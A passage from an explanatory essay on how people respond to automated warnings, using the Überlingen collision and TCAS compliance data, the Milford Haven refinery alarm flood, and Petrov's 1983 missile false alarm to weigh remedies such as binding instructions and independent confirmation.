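Their mistake was to overlook the other crew. The table gives rough estimates of the vertical gap between the aircraft at the point where they collided. It assumes that the Tupolev started about 50 feet higher, and that a crew obeying TCAS waited five seconds and then climbed or descended at 1,500 feet a minute. The bottom row uses the Tupolev's recorded descent.

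| | Boeing descends, as TCAS instructed | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS instructed | about 1,600 feet | about 800 feet |
| Tupolev stays level | about 800 feet | less than 100 feet |
| Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed | collision | about 1,100 feet |

The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing's crew had also ignored TCAS. The Tupolev would have been safe even if its crew had done nothing, because the Boeing was already descending. The planes collided only because one crew obeyed the system and the other did the opposite. This is why the BFU wanted every crew in the world to respond in the same way, whatever the pilots thought best.

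The Tupolev's crew also had no information beyond what TCAS had that could justify overruling it. They could see the Boeing's lights but could not judge its altitude in the dark with nothing to compare them with. The controller told them that the traffic was to their right when it was to their left, and he did not know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do. BFU accepted that the pilot should have the final decision, but held that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

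The rules did not make this clear. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and labelled the instruction to climb a "recommendation". The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The crew had passed a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator.

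Several other safeguards also failed that night. The Zurich roster listed two controllers, but one had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen, and nothing on the screen showed this. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through because of the maintenance work. A manager who had counted these safeguards would have thought the two aircraft were well protected.

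### A binding rule and how pilots follow it

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. The European Union's Regulation 1332/2011 likewise requires pilots to follow TCAS immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. OPSGROUP, a network for flight operations staff, gives terrain and a stall as examples of such danger. A TCAS instruction is still called an advisory, but it is no longer advice in this report's sense, because pilots may reject it only when following it would be dangerous.

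Crews often still did not follow instructions after the rule changed. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check how crews responded. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that over nine million flight hours, crews followed 38% of the instructions and either did not follow or flew opposite to 58%. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after an instruction, so some crews were late rather than unwilling, but they were still flying almost a third of the instructions incorrectly.

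Reports of the study differ on how often crews flew the wrong way. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, gives 34% of all instructions. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports up to 22%, probably only for instructions to climb or descend. About half of the pilots who received those instructions did not reach the required vertical speed, although the researchers allowed a generous margin.

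If the two crews responded independently, the overall figures would imply that one crew follows the advice and the other flies the opposite way in about 26% of encounters (2 × 0.38 × 0.34). This combination led to the collision at Überlingen. The calculation overstates the danger, because many of these aircraft would have missed each other anyway, and some of the opposite movements may have been brief. Even so, coordinated advice loses its value quickly when only some people follow it. At 38% compliance, both crews would follow it in only about 14% of encounters.

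According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol said its study was "not well placed" to determine whether safety had suffered. Radar data show what the aircraft did but not why, and according to the summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, the researchers did not examine the reasons. They also recorded an average of 50 aircraft a day flying in a mode that announces traffic but never issues an instruction. An airline may therefore have fitted TCAS to every aircraft and still have some flying without its avoidance instructions.

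Gaps in training may partly explain the poor response. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that about 5% of pilots in events where a crew did not follow TCAS had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Training covered the less common and more demanding instructions, such as a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

Measured compliance also depends on how strictly researchers define it. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, reported that pilots complied for 96.6% of an instruction's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A pilot who responds two seconds late may still score high on the first measure while failing the second.

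The threshold rule for heeding a warning implies that pilots should obey an instruction even if it is probably unnecessary. A needless climb takes a few moments and makes some extra work for the controller, while ignoring a true warning can kill everyone on two aircraft.

### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

A pilot may receive a TCAS instruction only a few times in a career, while operators in a refinery control room may receive hundreds of alarms in a shift. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disturbed several of its units. Staff kept running the one that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, an explosion there injured 26 people.

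*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists the main failures. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process, and the number of alarms made their response less effective. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Liquid could not leave through the closed valve, so it built up and overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, where refineries burn off waste gas. A corroded pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

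HSE's later guidance, *Better alarm handling* (2000), reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If an operator needs 10 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, two operators working without a pause could deal with 132. More than half would have gone unread however conscientious the operators were, because of cognitive overload rather than desensitisation.

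The alarms also gave little help in choosing which to read. According to the same guidance, the system displayed 87% of them as high priority and did not make the safety-critical ones stand out.

EEMUA 191, the guidance on alarm systems that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published in 1999, suggests an average of no more than one alarm every 10 minutes in normal operation, and no more than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at about 25 times the suggested rate for a major upset. The suggested rates reflect the work that each alarm creates, since someone has to notice it, find the cause, choose a response and check that it has worked.

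Engineers have also narrowed what counts as an alarm. The American standard ISA-18.2 defines one as a signal of a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A plant that follows the standard reviews each proposed alarm and records what could go wrong, what the operator should do and how long they have to do it. Few drug-interaction alerts would meet the standard's definition, judging by the 9% that justified further action in the Swedish study.

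### Why engineers give an operator limited credit

Safety engineers assume that people will sometimes fail to respond to alarms, even when the alarms are few and clear. In layer of protection analysis, a common method, they usually assume that an operator fails to respond correctly one time in 10, and they use that figure only if the operator has enough time, a clear procedure and training. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, similarly lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system, through which most alarms reach the operator.

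The limit exists partly because an alarm and the fault it warns of may share a cause. At Milford Haven, the control system that sounded the alarms also showed the closed valve as open. The upset that required an urgent response also set off a flood of alarms, which made a correct response unlikely. Because such safeguards are not independent, engineers cannot simply multiply their chances of failure.

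Drug alerts fail far more often than one time in 10. In Leuven, doctors overrode 92.4% of the warnings about drugs that speed up the enzyme CYP3A4, and pharmacists wanted a change in 17.8% of the overrides they reviewed. Of every 100 such warnings, doctors followed about 8 and wrongly overrode about 16. Even if doctors were right to follow all 8, the alert failed in about two-thirds of the cases that needed action.

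But pharmacists at the hospital also reviewed overrides, and doctors accepted 79.2% of their recommendations. If that rate also held for this type of alert, the alert and the pharmacist together would have failed in about 14% of the cases that needed action, close to the 10% failure rate that engineers assume. This estimate assumes that pharmacists reviewed every override and that corrections made after the order still came in time.

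### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new missile-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov had to assess the warning and report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide on a response. He told them it was a false alarm.

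No official Soviet report on the incident seems to be public, so what we know of his reasons comes mostly from interviews he gave years later. In 1999 he told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he had been taught to expect a massive American attack, and that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which the military had put into service before it was fully ready. In a 2013 interview with the BBC, he said that the warning had passed through its automatic checks suspiciously fast, and that the staff who examined the satellite images had not seen a missile. Soviet ground radar did not detect any missiles either, but it could confirm an attack only some minutes after a launch, so the lack of a radar detection could not have been his first reason.

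Petrov told the BBC that he thought the odds had been 50-50. He also recalled "a funny feeling in my gut", which suggests that he reached his judgment before his reasons were as orderly as he later made them.

The number of missiles was still good evidence. Suppose the chance of a real attack that night was 1 in 10,000, a real attack would certainly trigger a warning, and the system gave a false warning on one night in 1,000. Given a warning, the odds of a real attack are about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance. Now suppose only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false warnings usually show only a few. The odds fall to about 1 to 1,000. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound, and it used a fact about American strategy that the computer did not take into account.

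Researchers such as Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, attribute the warning to sunlight reflected from high clouds. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the alignment of the satellite, the sun and the missile fields made the reflections look like launches.

Petrov's decision is the best-known example of a person rightly rejecting a machine's warning, but it is not an example of alert fatigue. He judged the warning on its merits and looked for other evidence, unlike a doctor who closes an alert in under a second. It is unclear how close the world came to war. In a 2006 statement, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country would have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system. Russia had an interest in saying so, but if the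 statement was true, there were further checks after Petrov's.

The threshold rule favours obeying TCAS but not the satellite warning, because a needless nuclear launch would have killed millions of people. Requiring officers to treat every such warning as true would have been disastrous.

### What each remedy risks

After these failures, each field changed its warnings, the number of them, the rules for responding or the checks around them.

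| Remedy | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Better warnings | TCAS software that can reverse its instructions in more situations | Frequent reversals may cost the system its pilots' trust |
| Fewer warnings | Limits on alarm rates in process plants | Designers may remove a warning that would have mattered |
| Binding instructions | The rule that TCAS overrides the controller | Pilots must obey when the instruction is wrong, or may not obey at all |
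| Automatic response | Autopilots that carry out TCAS instructions | People may override the automation when its action looks dangerous |
| Independent confirmation | Radar as a check on missile-warning satellites | Checking takes time, and the sources may fail together |

The first of these problems affected the software at Überlingen. TCAS could reverse its instructions when a crew did the opposite, but only if the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended almost side by side, so TCAS never reversed its instructions. The BFU explained that the designers had set such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined trust in the system. A later version, TCAS II 7.1, can reverse in this situation, and the European Union has required it on airliners since December 2015. Designers who improve a warning for rare cases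 therefore have to decide how much instability pilots will tolerate in ordinary ones.

Reducing the number of warnings gives people more time for those that remain. Airbus, for example, describes a function that cuts the number of TCAS instructions in congested airspace. But designers have to decide in advance which warnings are unnecessary, and an accident may come from a combination of events that nobody foresaw. At Milford Haven, suppressing routine alarms during the upset would have helped the operators only if the alarms about the flare system had been kept.

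A binding instruction can be wrong if the information behind it is wrong or incomplete. In the Philadelphia hard-stop trial, four patients waited for drugs they needed because the software blocked the order. Pilots have an exception for such cases, but allowing an exception for every doubt would bring back the problem that the rule was meant to solve. The European radar data also suggest that, without practice, many crews respond late or wrongly even when there is a rule. An organisation that makes advice binding and assumes that everyone complies may be relying on another safeguard that people don't follow.

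Airbus makes a function that helps crews follow an instruction from the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, through the autopilot and the guidance on their displays. Process plants go further and use automatic shutdown systems, called trips, for hazards they cannot leave to an operator. Both remove some of the delay and error in a human response. But Pritchett and Fleming found that although an automatic response to TCAS increased full compliance overall, it greatly reduced compliance with instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have taken control because the aircraft seemed to be heading towards the danger. The researchers' training programme was effective without this drawback, while changes to the cockpit's traffic display made no significant difference. Automatic trips carry a different risk, because an unnecessary shutdown requires an extra restart, which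 can be dangerous.

Independent confirmation is the most attractive remedy when there is time. The Soviet Union later placed satellites in a different orbit, which gave its officers a second view of the missile fields. In the United States, a training tape in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of Soviet attacks. According to a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*, staff checked the sensors directly and found no missiles.

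The pilots at Überlingen had 36 seconds between the instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and the collision. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, argued that checking with a controller at that point would defeat the purpose of the system. It recommended instead that TCAS send its instructions to controllers automatically, so that a controller would know not to contradict them.

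The case for making TCAS binding therefore rests on conditions that few other advisory systems meet: there is no time to check, the crew usually knows less than the system, obeying does little harm, and the advice works best when everyone follows it. Doctors who receive a drug-interaction alert usually have time to check, and they often know something about the patient that the software doesn't. A hospital that wants them to stop ignoring dangerous combinations could use the engineers' test instead. It would keep only the alerts that require a response, measure how often doctors respond correctly, and claim no more protection from the system than those measurements support.
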